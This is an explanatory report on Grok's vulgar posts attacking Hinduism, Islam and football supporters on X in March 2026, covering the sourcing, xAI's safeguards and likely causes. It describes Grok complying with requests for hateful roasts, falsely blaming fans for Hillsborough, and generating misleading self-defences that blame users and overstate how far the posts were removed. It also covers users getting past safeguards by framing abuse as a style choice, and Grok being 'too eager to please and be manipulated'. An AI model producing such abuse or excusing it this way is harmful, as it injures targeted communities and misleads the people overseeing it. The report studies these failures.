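# Grok's vulgar posts about Hinduism and Islam on X in March 2026

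## What Grok is and how it posts on X

In early March 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to be "vulgar", and some of Grok's public answers attacked Hinduism and Islam in profane and racist terms. Most accounts of the episode trace back to one article by the British broadcaster Sky News, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, which also describes abuse of football clubs and quotes the British government's condemnation. The posts that Sky News flagged to X were removed. By 8 March X was investigating, according to a Reuters report that cited Sky, but X had not announced any new protection against such requests.

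### Who makes Grok and who owns X

Grok is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next, which lets it write an answer to almost any question. It was developed by xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. X is the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022.

The two businesses started apart and merged in steps. The dates are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a prospectus that Musk's rocket company filed in June 2026 before offering its shares to the public. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. When the vulgar posts appeared about a month later, the chatbot and the network therefore belonged to the same company, with Musk as its chief executive and chairman. SpaceX expected Musk to hold roughly 82% of the votes even after the share sale.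 (The name xAI has since gone out of use. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the change that July.)

One company built Grok, ran its account and owned the platform where its posts appeared. This matters because safe-harbour laws, which shield platforms from liability for what their users post, developed around cases where a stranger writes the post and the platform hosts it. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it relies on these laws in the United States and the European Union. It also warned them that offensive or illegal output from Grok could expose it to claims, investigations and liability.

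### From a tag to a public reply

Selecting the Grok icon in X's menu opens a chat that nobody else sees unless the user copies it elsewhere. According to X's help page, the user can type a question or pick a suggested one, and can delete the chat history later.

The March 2026 posts came from a different feature. When a user writes "@grok" in a post with a question or instruction, the Grok account can post an answer underneath. Anyone on X can read, share or dispute the answer.

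Users can also tag Grok in replies to other people's posts. If someone posts photographs of a temple festival, for example, another user can reply, tag Grok and ask for something insulting. Grok's answer then appears in the first person's thread, where people who never asked for it can see it. In a private chat, only the person who requested the insult would see it.

*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, provides the best measurements of the feature, based on a sample of 41,735 interactions between 15 August and 17 November 2025. xAI had just opened tagging to all X users, with tighter limits for those who did not pay. The researchers counted more than 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in the last seven days of August. Grok answered about 62% of requests over the whole period, so a week like that one would produce about 4.4 million public replies. No staff of moderators could read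 that many before they were posted, so any checks before publication have to be automatic.

Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. A reply becomes notorious when people copy it and pass it on, as happened in March, when X users flagged the offensive answers with screenshots, according to Business Today (2026). People mainly use the feature to get information, not comic abuse. About half of the sampled interactions were requests for information and another fifth were fact-checks, while creative or generative requests of all kinds made up 12.4%. The sampling stopped in November 2025, so it doesn't cover the vulgar requests made in the spring.

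According to the study, Grok normally leaves more than a third of requests unanswered, so an unanswered request for vulgarity in March is weak evidence that xAI had blocked the word. When the researchers looked for Grok's replies again after 48 hours, they could retrieve only 85% of them, and in most of the missing cases they checked, the user's request was gone too. A missing reply may therefore have disappeared because the user deleted the request, rather than because X removed the reply.

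Users can report Grok's answers only after it has generated them. They report its public replies on X the same way as any other post. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, directs people to X's reporting tools for harmful Grok content on X, and to a flag icon for answers in Grok's own apps and website.

### How xAI and Musk sold Grok

From the start, xAI advertised Grok's personality as well as its abilities. When Musk unveiled the chatbot on 4 November 2023, the company's announcement, quoted in The Conversation, promised answers with "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", and told people who hate humour not to use it. Two days later, Fortune's *Meet Grok* (2023) repeated those phrases in its headline and presented Grok as a challenger to OpenAI's ChatGPT. X's help page still calls Grok "Your Humorous AI Assistant" in its title and names the comic science-fiction novel *The Hitchhiker's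 Guide to the Galaxy* as an inspiration.

According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts*, xAI marketed Grok as having no sense of propriety, and Musk repeatedly bragged about this while most other developers were setting strict limits on hateful or abusive text. This description goes further than the launch announcement, where a "rebellious streak" could have meant little more than cheekiness, but Musk later spoke in similar terms. In March 2026, he said of xAI's image and video generator that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. In the US, an R rating means that under-17s must be accompanied by an adult to see a film. Musk's remark did not set a rule for Grok's text.

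xAI also sells a franker Grok as a setting. The prospectus, as PC Gamer quotes it, lists a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice among features meant to be less reserved, and concedes that they may bring regulators, lawsuits and angry advertisers. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* describes "Unhinged" as a combative personality setting. Social Media Today went on to attribute the March abuse to this mode. That is doubtful. SpaceX lists "Unhinged" as a voice feature, the March posts were written replies, and in Sky News's account the users simply asked for vulgarity in the text of their posts.

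SpaceX also calls Grok a "truth-seeking" model in its prospectus, and defines the term as a relentless pursuit of what is objectively true, grounded in evidence and logic. That claim fits awkwardly with the jokes on a public feed, where people tag the same account to settle factual disputes and to get insults. If a screenshot leaves out the request, readers lose the only sign of which kind of reply they are seeing.

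### System prompts, safeguards and roasts

What a chatbot writes depends partly on its training and partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer that it receives with every user request. Users normally don't see these instructions, which can set a tone, forbid a subject or tell the model how to treat a certain kind of question. A small change to them can have large effects. Grok at one point kept bringing up South African racial politics. According to PC Gamer, the explanation given afterwards was that "an unauthorised modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

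Safeguards are measures to stop a chatbot from producing or publishing harmful text. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, or they can filter its answers before they are posted. Both differ from deleting a post after a complaint, when people have already read it. In July 2025, eight months before the attacks on Hinduism and Islam, xAI claimed to have introduced something like a filter after Grok posted antisemitic comments. In a statement on the chatbot's account, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

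Many of the users asked for a "roast", a string of comic insults aimed at a person or group. The term comes from a kind of comedy evening at which the guest of honour accepts being insulted. On X, the person asking for the roast is usually not the target, and the target has not agreed to it. In a reply about posts on football disasters, quoted by MyJoyOnline, Grok's account attributed its answers to users who had "prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts". This describes the requests accurately enough, but the reply was itself generated by Grok and is not a statement from xAI about how the system works.

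### The image scandal of January 2026

Governments and regulators in several countries had already acted against Grok before the March posts. Around the turn of the year, users had found that it would publicly edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or stripped of their clothes. Masnick and Bode, in *Grok stories*, their coverage on the technology blog Techdirt, recount that Musk at first joined in, asking Grok for a bikini picture of himself and calling the result "perfect", and later warned that people who misused the tool would "suffer consequences". Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access to Grok. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent X an order. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation and the government threatened a ban. X then announced technical measures to stop the Grok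 account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for both paying and non-paying users, according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material was still on the service.

X's announcement covered only images, so the limits introduced after the January scandal did not apply when users asked Grok for verbal abuse in March. The scandal did affect how people received the March posts. Governments were now seeing a second failure by the same public account within a single quarter. Sky News noted near the top of its report that Britain had threatened a ban only two months earlier, and Reuters mentioned the vulgar posts alongside the investigations, bans and demands for safeguards that the images had prompted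 around the world.

### Insulting a religion, its followers or an ethnic group

Reports on the March posts use "racist", "hateful" and "anti-religious" almost interchangeably, but the differences matter when judging whether a post broke a law. A post can insult a religion, meaning its doctrines, gods, prophets, scriptures or rites. Calling a belief absurd, however coarsely, does this without making a claim about any living person. A post can also abuse the religion's followers, for instance by declaring that everyone who holds the belief is stupid or dangerous. Or it can abuse an ethnic group, people who share an ancestry or national origin, whatever they believe. An atheist from a Hindu family in Gujarat is a target of a slur against Indians but not of an attack on Hindu doctrine.

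Legislators have restricted different kinds of speech about religions and their followers. A law that protects religious feeling can cover mockery of a god. A law against stirring up hatred protects people, so it may allow that mockery but punish a call to hate those who worship the god. Race laws generally cover descent and origin, not theology. The same reply from Grok could therefore be an offence in one country and lawful, if repellent, in another.

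Abuse usually mixes attacks on a religion, its followers and their origins. Most Hindus live in India, so a jeer at Hindus easily doubles as a jeer at Indians. Muslims belong to many nations, yet hostile writers often treat them as a single foreign people. Sky News's wording also mixes religion and race. It said the replies contained profanities about Islam and Hinduism, "disparaging the religions with racist vitriol". Read literally, this means the replies attacked the two faiths in racist terms. Greenberg summarised the same Sky analysis in *Grok Generating Vulgar Posts and Targeting UK Football in New Trend* and wrote that the remarks were aimed particularly at Muslims and Hindus, which makes the target the people rather than the faiths. Greenberg was paraphrasing and gave no further examples, so this version adds little evidence. Sky News's written report gave the religious posts one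 sentence and quoted none of them, so it doesn't show how many replies attacked a creed, how many attacked believers and how many attacked people for their origins.

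## What users asked for and what Grok posted

Requests for vulgar comments from Grok had been increasing for some days before Sky News reported on them, and no published account dates the first one. By Saturday 7 March 2026 users had turned to politics, and reports that day described "extremely vulgar" roasts of Musk, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and British prime minister Keir Starmer. By Sunday evening the press was reporting abuse of football supporters, people who had died in disasters, Hinduism and Islam.

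### The weekend of 7 and 8 March

Only the post abusing Liverpool Football Club's supporters has a reported time. Grok published it on Saturday evening, according to JOE's *Liverpool launch complaint over despicable post made by X AI bot Grok* (2026). JOE, a British sport and entertainment site, ran the article on Sunday and credited the Daily Mail and the sports outlet The Athletic. The article covered the club's complaint to X and did not mention religion.

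The coverage first mentioned religion about an hour later. Sky's written report, by sports correspondent Rob Harris, is timed at 2.40 pm on the website of a local radio station that republished it. GB News had already published a football story, *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts' regarding Hillsborough, Diogo Jota and Munich* (Vurley, 2026), at 2.09 pm. The version updated at 2.46 pm credits Sky with the news that the offensive posts also concerned Islam and Hinduism.

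Harris also said in a video on Sky's X account that X and its safety teams were urgently investigating. The news agency Reuters took the story from that video. By 9.39 pm in Mumbai (4.09 pm in London), Indian readers could find the story in LatestLY's *Elon Musk's X, xAI launch investigation after Grok chatbot generates racist content*, which included the phrase "vulgar tirades disparaging Hinduism and Islam" in its first paragraph.

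None of these reports gives a date for the posts about religion. Users may have asked for posts about politicians first, then religions, then football clubs, or they may have asked for all three in the same few hours.

In *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*, Carroll (2026) reported for Sky that on Monday 9 March a committee of British MPs questioned the X executive Wifredo Fernández about the Hillsborough posts. Carroll repeated Harris's finding about Islam and Hinduism in almost the same words and added no examples.

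### "Don't hold back"

An account with the branding of Celtic, a Glasgow football club, asked Grok to be vulgar about the club's main rival, Rangers, and added "don't hold back". The account may have had no connection with Celtic. Sky News reported that Grok's public reply blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox disaster, in which 66 people died at Rangers' stadium. The two teams met in the Scottish Cup on the Sunday that Sky's report appeared, and Greenberg noted that the match ended with fans of both clubs on the pitch and a number of arrests.

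Harris quoted only three words of the request and did not say whether the user had mentioned Ibrox. If the user had not, Grok made an accusation about 66 deaths when it had been asked only for insults.

The Athletic printed the request behind the Liverpool post, and Empire of the Kop's *Liverpool push for offensive AI posts about Hillsborough to be taken down* (2026) repeated it for the club's fans. The user asked for a vulgar post about Liverpool, "especially their fans", and told Grok not to forget Hillsborough and Heysel. Here too the user wrote "don't hold back". Hillsborough is the Sheffield stadium where a crush in 1989 led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters. Heysel is the Brussels stadium where 39 people died at a Liverpool match in 1985.

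Grok's reply compared the supporters to animals and blamed them for Hillsborough. The police made the same accusation at the time, and the families of the dead campaigned against it for decades, until new inquests in 2016 found that the dead had been unlawfully killed and cleared the fans. Grok's claim about who caused the disaster was therefore misinformation, although Social Media Today judged its football comments offensive "but not actually misinformation" because they referred to real events.

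Other users asked about the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players, and about Diogo Jota, the Liverpool forward who died in a car crash with his brother, André Silva, in the summer of 2025. Less is on record about these replies than about the one on Hillsborough. Reporters described them only as vulgar or mocking.

Sports Illustrated's *Man Utd, Liverpool defeat Elon Musk AI battle* reports that anonymous users made the football requests to offend fans of the two clubs. Social Media Today took them to be fans of rival teams. This is likely, though a Celtic badge on an account is weak evidence of it.

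### Grok's replies to people who objected

Some X users complained to Grok under the posts, and it generated replies defending them. One user objected to a post's hatred of Liverpool fans. Grok replied that the post "doesn't qualify as hate speech under UK law", because hate speech requires stirring up hatred against a protected characteristic such as race or religion, and "Football club fans aren't protected". The exchange then turned to the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings criminal cases in England and Wales and had been pursuing fans who mocked the Hillsborough disaster in chants. Grok replied that its own post was different because it was "an AI's prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter".

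Grok blamed users for requesting "vulgar roasts" in a reply that Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* printed at length. Grok also wrote that it followed prompts "without added censorship", that the posts had been removed from X after complaints, and that there had been "No initiation of harm on my end". The claim about removal was only partly right, as Inside World Football found on 9 March that some of the posts were still visible.

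These defences do not fit together well. If the posts were lawful, Grok had no need to tell users that they were exaggerated, and neither point is relevant to who asked for them. A language model responds to the complaint it is given, so a new complaint can easily produce a new excuse. By Sunday afternoon xAI had not commented publicly, leaving users with only the chatbot's explanations.

The legal defence in Grok's reply rests on the claim that football fans lack a protection that religious and racial groups have. During the same trend, Grok was also publishing abuse about Islam and Hinduism, which Sky called racist. By the test in Grok's reply, those posts were more likely to count as hate speech than the ones about football. No report quotes Grok answering anyone who complained about them.

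### The replies about Islam and Hinduism

Everything on record about these replies comes from Harris, who called them "highly offensive". He did not say how many responses Sky looked at or how it chose them. Newspapers often print abuse with the worst words blanked out, and a few lines quoted that way would have made it much clearer what Grok posted.

The requests are missing too. Harris's opening sentence links the racist posts to users who asked for "vulgar" comments, so the prompts probably used that word or something close to it. It isn't clear whether the users also named a religion or asked for racism. From Sky's account, Grok could have complied with requests for racist abuse of Muslims, for example, or added the racism itself when asked only for a rude joke about a religious festival. The second would be a worse failure.

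Harris also did not explain what made the replies racist. Neither he nor Carroll mentioned Indians, Pakistanis, Arabs or any other ethnic or national group, so Sky may have used "racist" loosely to mean religious hatred. But a broadcaster has reasons to be careful with the word, and neither article settles the question.

None of the coverage gives a view count for any of the religious replies or names an account that asked for one, and no archived copy has been found. The coverage also lacks the kind of detail available about Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that the chatbot had invoked Hitler in those posts, but no comparable detail is available for the March 2026 posts about either religion.

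### How the story changed in retelling

Several later reports probably add little to what Sky found. *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, Elliott's article for the London radio station LBC, described "streams of public posts" about Islam and Hinduism. That suggests a large number, but the article gave no figure and quoted no post on religion. The rest of it followed Sky's closely, including the Celtic-branded account and the government statement made to Sky, so "streams" is probably a livelier word for what Harris had already reported. LatestLY's "tirades" had the same weakness. LatestLY rated its own article three out of five for trustworthiness because the story rested on Sky and lacked official confirmation.

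A more serious difference appears in *X Investigates Grok AI*, an article for the African technology site Techsoma, where Moyosore (2026) reports that Harris tried Grok himself with prompts likely to produce something extreme. If so, the religious posts would show what Grok could be made to write, but would be poor evidence that members of the public were asking for such things. Sky's own text suggests that the requests did come from the public. Harris wrote about Grok's public responses and a trend among X users, and mentioned having "seen" requests that got no answer. His account is first-hand, and Moyosore's report offers no reason to prefer another.

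India's Business Today also reported that Grok had been "making racially insensitive remarks about traffic incidents". It attributed the claim to users but named no user and described no post. The article relies on Sky's reporting, through Reuters, and on GB News. Neither Sky nor Reuters mentioned traffic, and no other source for the phrase has turned up.

GB News mentioned one road accident, the crash that killed Jota and his brother. Business Today's writer or an editor most likely condensed a list of offensive posts and mixed up the car crash with the racism. The writer may instead have seen a screenshot of another reply, since the same article mentions users sharing screenshots. Without that screenshot, Business Today's remark cannot count as a separate example of what Grok posted.

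### Screenshots, a video and a confession of sorts

Reuters reported in *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) that it "could not immediately verify" the video attached to Sky's post, and that X and xAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment. News agencies use this wording when they repeat a rival's story before checking it, so it does not suggest that Reuters thought the video was false. The Reuters story carried the news to many other outlets, but it did not independently confirm the evidence, and neither did reports that copied it.

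Screenshots are the other kind of evidence, but they are easy to manipulate. Anyone can crop out the request or use a web browser to change the text on the page before taking the picture. Even a complete, unaltered screenshot can mislead if Grok only repeated words the user dictated. The usual check is to open the original post, which is impossible once it has been deleted. When X took down the posts that Sky had flagged, it protected people from seeing them but also removed the best way to prove what they contained.

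There is stronger evidence that the football posts are real. On Sunday a picture caption in Vurley's article still called them "purported", but by Monday Fernández was telling MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that X had acted on them. An executive had no reason to admit to forgeries, and two large clubs had complained about specific posts. But the question to Fernández was about Hillsborough, and his answer did not mention Islam or Hinduism. The British government's condemnation doesn't clearly cover the religious posts either. Harris reported it directly after the finding on religion, but Inside World Football reported the same words, given to the BBC, as a response to the posts about football disasters, so officials may never have seen the religious replies.

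There is still good reason to think Grok posted them. A named reporter at a national broadcaster described them, and his account of the football posts in the same article proved accurate. Grok is also known to have answered similar requests that weekend, and users looking for the most offensive targets they could think of would probably have included religion.

Sky's wording could describe ten posts or ten thousand, so the scale is unclear. X users tagged Grok more than seven million times in one week of August 2025. With that much traffic, a reporter looking for foul replies about religion could have found a dozen even if few people were asking for them.

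### Why football got more coverage

There is no evidence that users asked Grok for more abuse of football clubs than of religions, and no one has counted either kind of request. The difference in news coverage has more to do with how newsrooms work and who complained.

Liverpool and Manchester United each had a press office and a grievance that could be stated in one sentence. Their complaints to X were newsworthy, and reporters could cover them without repeating the insults. Several outlets also quoted Ian Byrne, a Liverpool MP who was at Hillsborough in 1989. Hinduism and Islam have no central office that reporters could call on a Sunday. The reports by Harris, Vurley and Elliott do not quote any Hindu or Muslim organisation or mention that anyone had approached one.

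The Hillsborough post also contained a falsehood that an inquest had contradicted, so an editor could safely call it false and explain why. An editor has no such finding to cite against a profanity about a god or a prophet, and quoting the words would offend the same readers again. This difficulty may be why Harris wrote only one sentence and included no examples, though he did not give his reasons.

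Harris covers sport, as does The Athletic, which reported the Liverpool story early. JOE filed its article under football. Once the Liverpool request had been published word for word, any other outlet could build a story around it. For the religious posts, other outlets had only Sky's description to copy.

The Sky Sports website ran a version of the Sky News report that kept the references to the Hillsborough, Munich and Ibrox football disasters but cut those to Islam and Hinduism, so its readers would have thought the scandal was only about football.

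The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of harm done by AI, but its summaries of two March 2026 entries on Grok's offensive posts don't mention Hindus or Muslims. The summaries are AI-generated and labelled as such. The 8 March entry, OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026), identifies the communities harmed as the fans of Liverpool and Manchester United. The 9 March entry, OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), refers to "racist and hateful posts" and lists those affected as the general public and business.

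## Why a request for vulgarity produced attacks on religions

Swearing does not have to insult anyone. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok on X, includes an exchange about deadly rains in Nepal. A user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy into English, with curse words and in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Grok's version was profane but kept the message's sympathy and offer of help.

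The March 2026 requests were also about style, yet Sky News found racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism among Grok's replies. X promised an engineering investigation, but no technical findings are on record. The best evidence about the cause comes from xAI's safety documents, its account of an earlier failure and outside tests of Grok.

### From the request to the reply

When a user tags Grok, the model receives the system prompt and earlier posts from the thread along with the user's words. It writes its answer as a continuation of all this text.

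The thread can supply a target that the user never names. For example, someone who replies "be vulgar about this" to a video of Ramadan prayers makes Islam the target without mentioning it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of requests were replies in existing threads.

xAI's first chance to stop an attack on a religion comes before the model writes anything. An input filter, a separate program that checks requests, can reject one outright. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a safety document from that November, the company gives bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as examples of what its filters reject. Hate speech is not among them, though a list of examples doesn't prove that xAI had no such filter.

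The system prompt could also have allowed swearing while ruling out insults to people for their faith or origin. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI gives that model a fixed opening instruction reminding it of the company's safety policy when software developers connect to it. This is not evidence of what instructions the account on X had. The company, now called SpaceXAI, keeps a public repository of prompts for the account, but no report on the March posts quotes the instructions in force that weekend.

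The model then drafts a reply, and whether it refuses depends largely on its training. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes the company's most basic safeguard as declining requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm. Its policy for Grok 4.1 was a little wider, telling the model to refuse when a user clearly intends to break the law, "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". A user who asks for a filthy joke about a god does not clearly intend to break the law, and in many countries the joke would be legal, so Grok could have produced the abuse while behaving as xAI trained it to.

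xAI's policy depends on what the user intends to do next, but in March the harm came from the reply itself, which Grok's own account published. Such a policy can still be defended, because satirists have long mocked religion, and a chatbot that refused every rude joke about it would shield doctrines from ridicule as well as protecting believers.

The last automatic check is a filter on the finished draft. xAI announced a hate-speech filter in July 2025, and if it works, it should catch racist abuse however the user phrases the request. Either xAI was no longer using it by March, or it missed the replies that Sky saw. Neither the Grok 4.1 card nor xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published a month after the posts, describes this filter. The later card lists real-time safety monitoring, in a passage about automated tasks, among the measures xAI would continue to explore.

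Grok's account posts any draft that isn't blocked as a reply to the request. X could have shown answers to vulgar requests only to the people who made them, but the replies reporters described were public.

### The failures of May and July 2025

xAI had already blamed Grok's instructions for two failures. After the "unauthorized modification" of May 2025, the chatbot answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is no evidence. According to Czopek, xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. No user had to request anything offensive to set off that failure, so it has little in common with March 2026.

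The posts of July 2025 are a closer parallel, because they expressed hatred of Jews, a religious and ethnic group. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok then wrote that people with such surnames often appeared in "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler.

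The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the explanation posted on Grok's account. According to that explanation, xAI traced the posts to three passages in Grok's instructions by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which part causes a behaviour. One passage told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

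xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" to give an engaging answer, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. It said the instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, in particular, made Grok go along with unsavoury earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

The same mechanism could turn a request for vulgarity into religious hatred. If a user wrote "don't hold back" beneath a string of posts abusing Muslims, a model instructed to match the thread would copy its prejudice as well as its swearing.

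There are reasons to doubt that this happened in March. The July failure came within days of a known change to Grok's instructions, and nobody has reported a similar change before the March posts. The football requests that reporters published asked for abuse outright, so Grok could have produced it without copying the thread. xAI had also had eight months to remove the three passages, and had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July 2025.

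xAI's published prompts can't settle the question. Willison noticed that the line about offending the politically correct did not appear anywhere in the history of prompts that xAI had made public, and called its manual publishing process inadequate. Even a harmless published prompt from March 2026 would not prove that the live one was the same.

Web searches can also bring in offensive material. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", according to a later xAI statement that Willison also recorded. A model searching for comments about a religion could pick up abuse the same way, though there is no sign that Grok did so in March.

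Musk's account of the July 2025 episode fits the March 2026 posts better than xAI's three passages do. He wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", and that xAI was dealing with it.

### Which explanation fits March 2026

The simplest explanation is that Grok followed an instruction about style. Migliarini and colleagues ran Grok's replies from March to early October 2025 through Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09% of the total, and three people then read each flagged reply. Users usually got toxic replies by giving Grok a character to play or by swearing at it, after which Grok sometimes swore back. The researchers found that Grok was generally robust against direct abuse, but that its safeguards failed when users presented toxic language as a choice of style. They call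 this "shallow alignment."

The study's figures also show a gap in this explanation, because they document swearing on request but not racism. Detoxify classed 150 of the replies as obscene and 63 as insults, but none as an attack on an identity group.

That zero may be too low, because the period includes the antisemitic posts of July 2025. Many of those posts had disappeared from X, and the researchers collected less data that month. A program that looks for slurs would also miss a sneer about surnames. The researchers call their rate a lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them.

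Grok's training may explain how swearing about a religion became racist. A model trained on internet text has learned plenty of prejudice about believers, which it can draw on when asked for a roast. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) traces awareness of the problem to a 2021 study of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in which 66% of the completions involving Muslims referred to violence. Later researchers found that common Muslim names could still bring out bias after developers had trained models to avoid explicit prejudice. There is less evidence about Hinduism. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of financial advice from chatbots, describes the research on religious bias in language models as scant.

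A system prompt that favoured bluntness could have made abuse more likely. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that in May 2025 the instructions for the account on X described Grok as "extremely skeptical". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that Grok 4's prompt that summer permitted "politically incorrect statements" if they were well supported. Neither instruction permits racial abuse, and the second does not cover a string of profanities, because it requires statements to be well supported.

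Still, short instructions can have wide effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which updates up to 11 July 2025 moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions. Its answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left. xAI could therefore shift Grok's answers through the prompt without fully controlling them. Without the prompt, it is impossible to tell whether xAI did anything similar before the March posts.

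The weakest explanation is Social Media Today's claim that "unhinged mode" produced the posts. That mode is a voice setting, and it wasn't necessary, since people in the @GrokSet study got a foul-mouthed character just by describing one.

The remaining possible cause is Grok 4.20, a new model then in beta, or public testing. Looser limits in a new model would help explain the timing, but no source establishes which model answered on X that weekend. In its April card, xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 was available through its web and mobile apps and mentioned the model's use on X's website, but did not identify the model behind the account's public replies in March.

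xAI's own tests don't show that the new model was generally looser. The company used an automated audit, in which a program builds scenarios that press a model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat tests, compared with 33% for Grok 4.1. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the order was reversed, with 32% for Grok 4.20 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributed this to the new model's greater obedience to system prompts. A bad system prompt would probably have done more damage with Grok 4.20, and a bad user request more damage with Grok 4.1.

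These results come from the finished version, which may have differed from the March beta. xAI published no separate figure for religious abuse, and its main refusal test used prompts in six languages that did not include Hindi, although Grok supports it.

The explanation with the most evidence is that Grok was obeying the user. That explanation doesn't require a secret edit to the prompt or a faulty new model, and xAI's refusal policy left room for Grok to comply.

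### Signs that some limits existed

Sky News saw some requests for "vulgar" comments go unanswered and suggested that xAI might have programmed Grok not to respond to certain terms. But Grok usually leaves about four in ten requests unanswered, so some of these would have gone unanswered even without a block, and Sky did not say how many it had seen. A reporter could have tested the idea by sending the same request many times, with and without the word. Since Grok did answer other requests for vulgarity, any block was either partial or new.

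The other, firmer clue comes from February 2026, about three weeks before the March posts, when the American commentator Laura Loomer asked Grok for a picture of the Prophet Muhammad. Grok refused, replying that most Muslims worldwide would find such an image deeply blasphemous, according to Al Bawaba's *Laura Loomer asks Grok to generate AI image of Prophet Muhammad* (2026). It allowed no exception for artistic style or good intentions. Loomer objected that the United States is not a Muslim country.

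Grok could therefore refuse a request because it would offend believers, even when the user intended no crime. That went further than xAI's stated policy required. But Loomer had asked for an image, and had not asked Grok to be vulgar. The ban on depicting Muhammad is also a well-known rule that a model could learn from many articles, or that xAI could write into a prompt. In either case, the rule wouldn't necessarily stop Grok from swearing about Islam in words. Grok's stated reason doesn't show whether Grok learned the rule or was given it, because the model generated that reason too. No similar refusal involving a Hindu deity has come to light.

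### How Grok compares with other chatbots

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, tested whether chatbots would write jokes at a group's expense. They wrote 80 request templates, some friendly and some malicious, and filled them with 33 identities, including Jewish, Christian, Muslim, Hindu and atheist. They sent a total of 61,600 requests to five models, including the July 2025 version of Grok 4, which they chose as an example of a model trained with less censorship. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply provided the requested joke, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's in 97% of a sample.

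The researchers mainly looked for double standards. They asked for a Christian's joke about a Muslim, then for a Muslim's joke about a Christian, and compared how often the models refused. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 73% of the first kind of request and 60% of the second. The widest religious gap, between Jewish and atheist people, was 31.3 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.8 for Grok.

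A model that refuses nothing treats everyone equally, so a small gap doesn't make Grok safe. Other figures in the study do give a minimum for its refusals. When a request for a joke about Hindus said the speaker was Hindu, Grok's refusal rate was 8.75 percentage points lower than when the request named no speaker. A rate can't fall below zero, so Grok must have refused at least seven of the 80 requests that named no speaker. By the same calculation, it refused at least three of 80 for jokes about Muslims. For Claude, the minimums are 32 and 29. The true numbers may be much higher for both models, so the minimums can't be used to rank them, but they show that Grok 4 sometimes refused such jokes. The researchers tested the model outside X, without the threads and instructions that shape its public replies.

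The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared six chatbots in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism*, released in January 2026. The comparison covered more than 25,000 chats held between August and October 2025, ranging from survey questions to longer conversations, document summaries and images. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok scored 21, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*.

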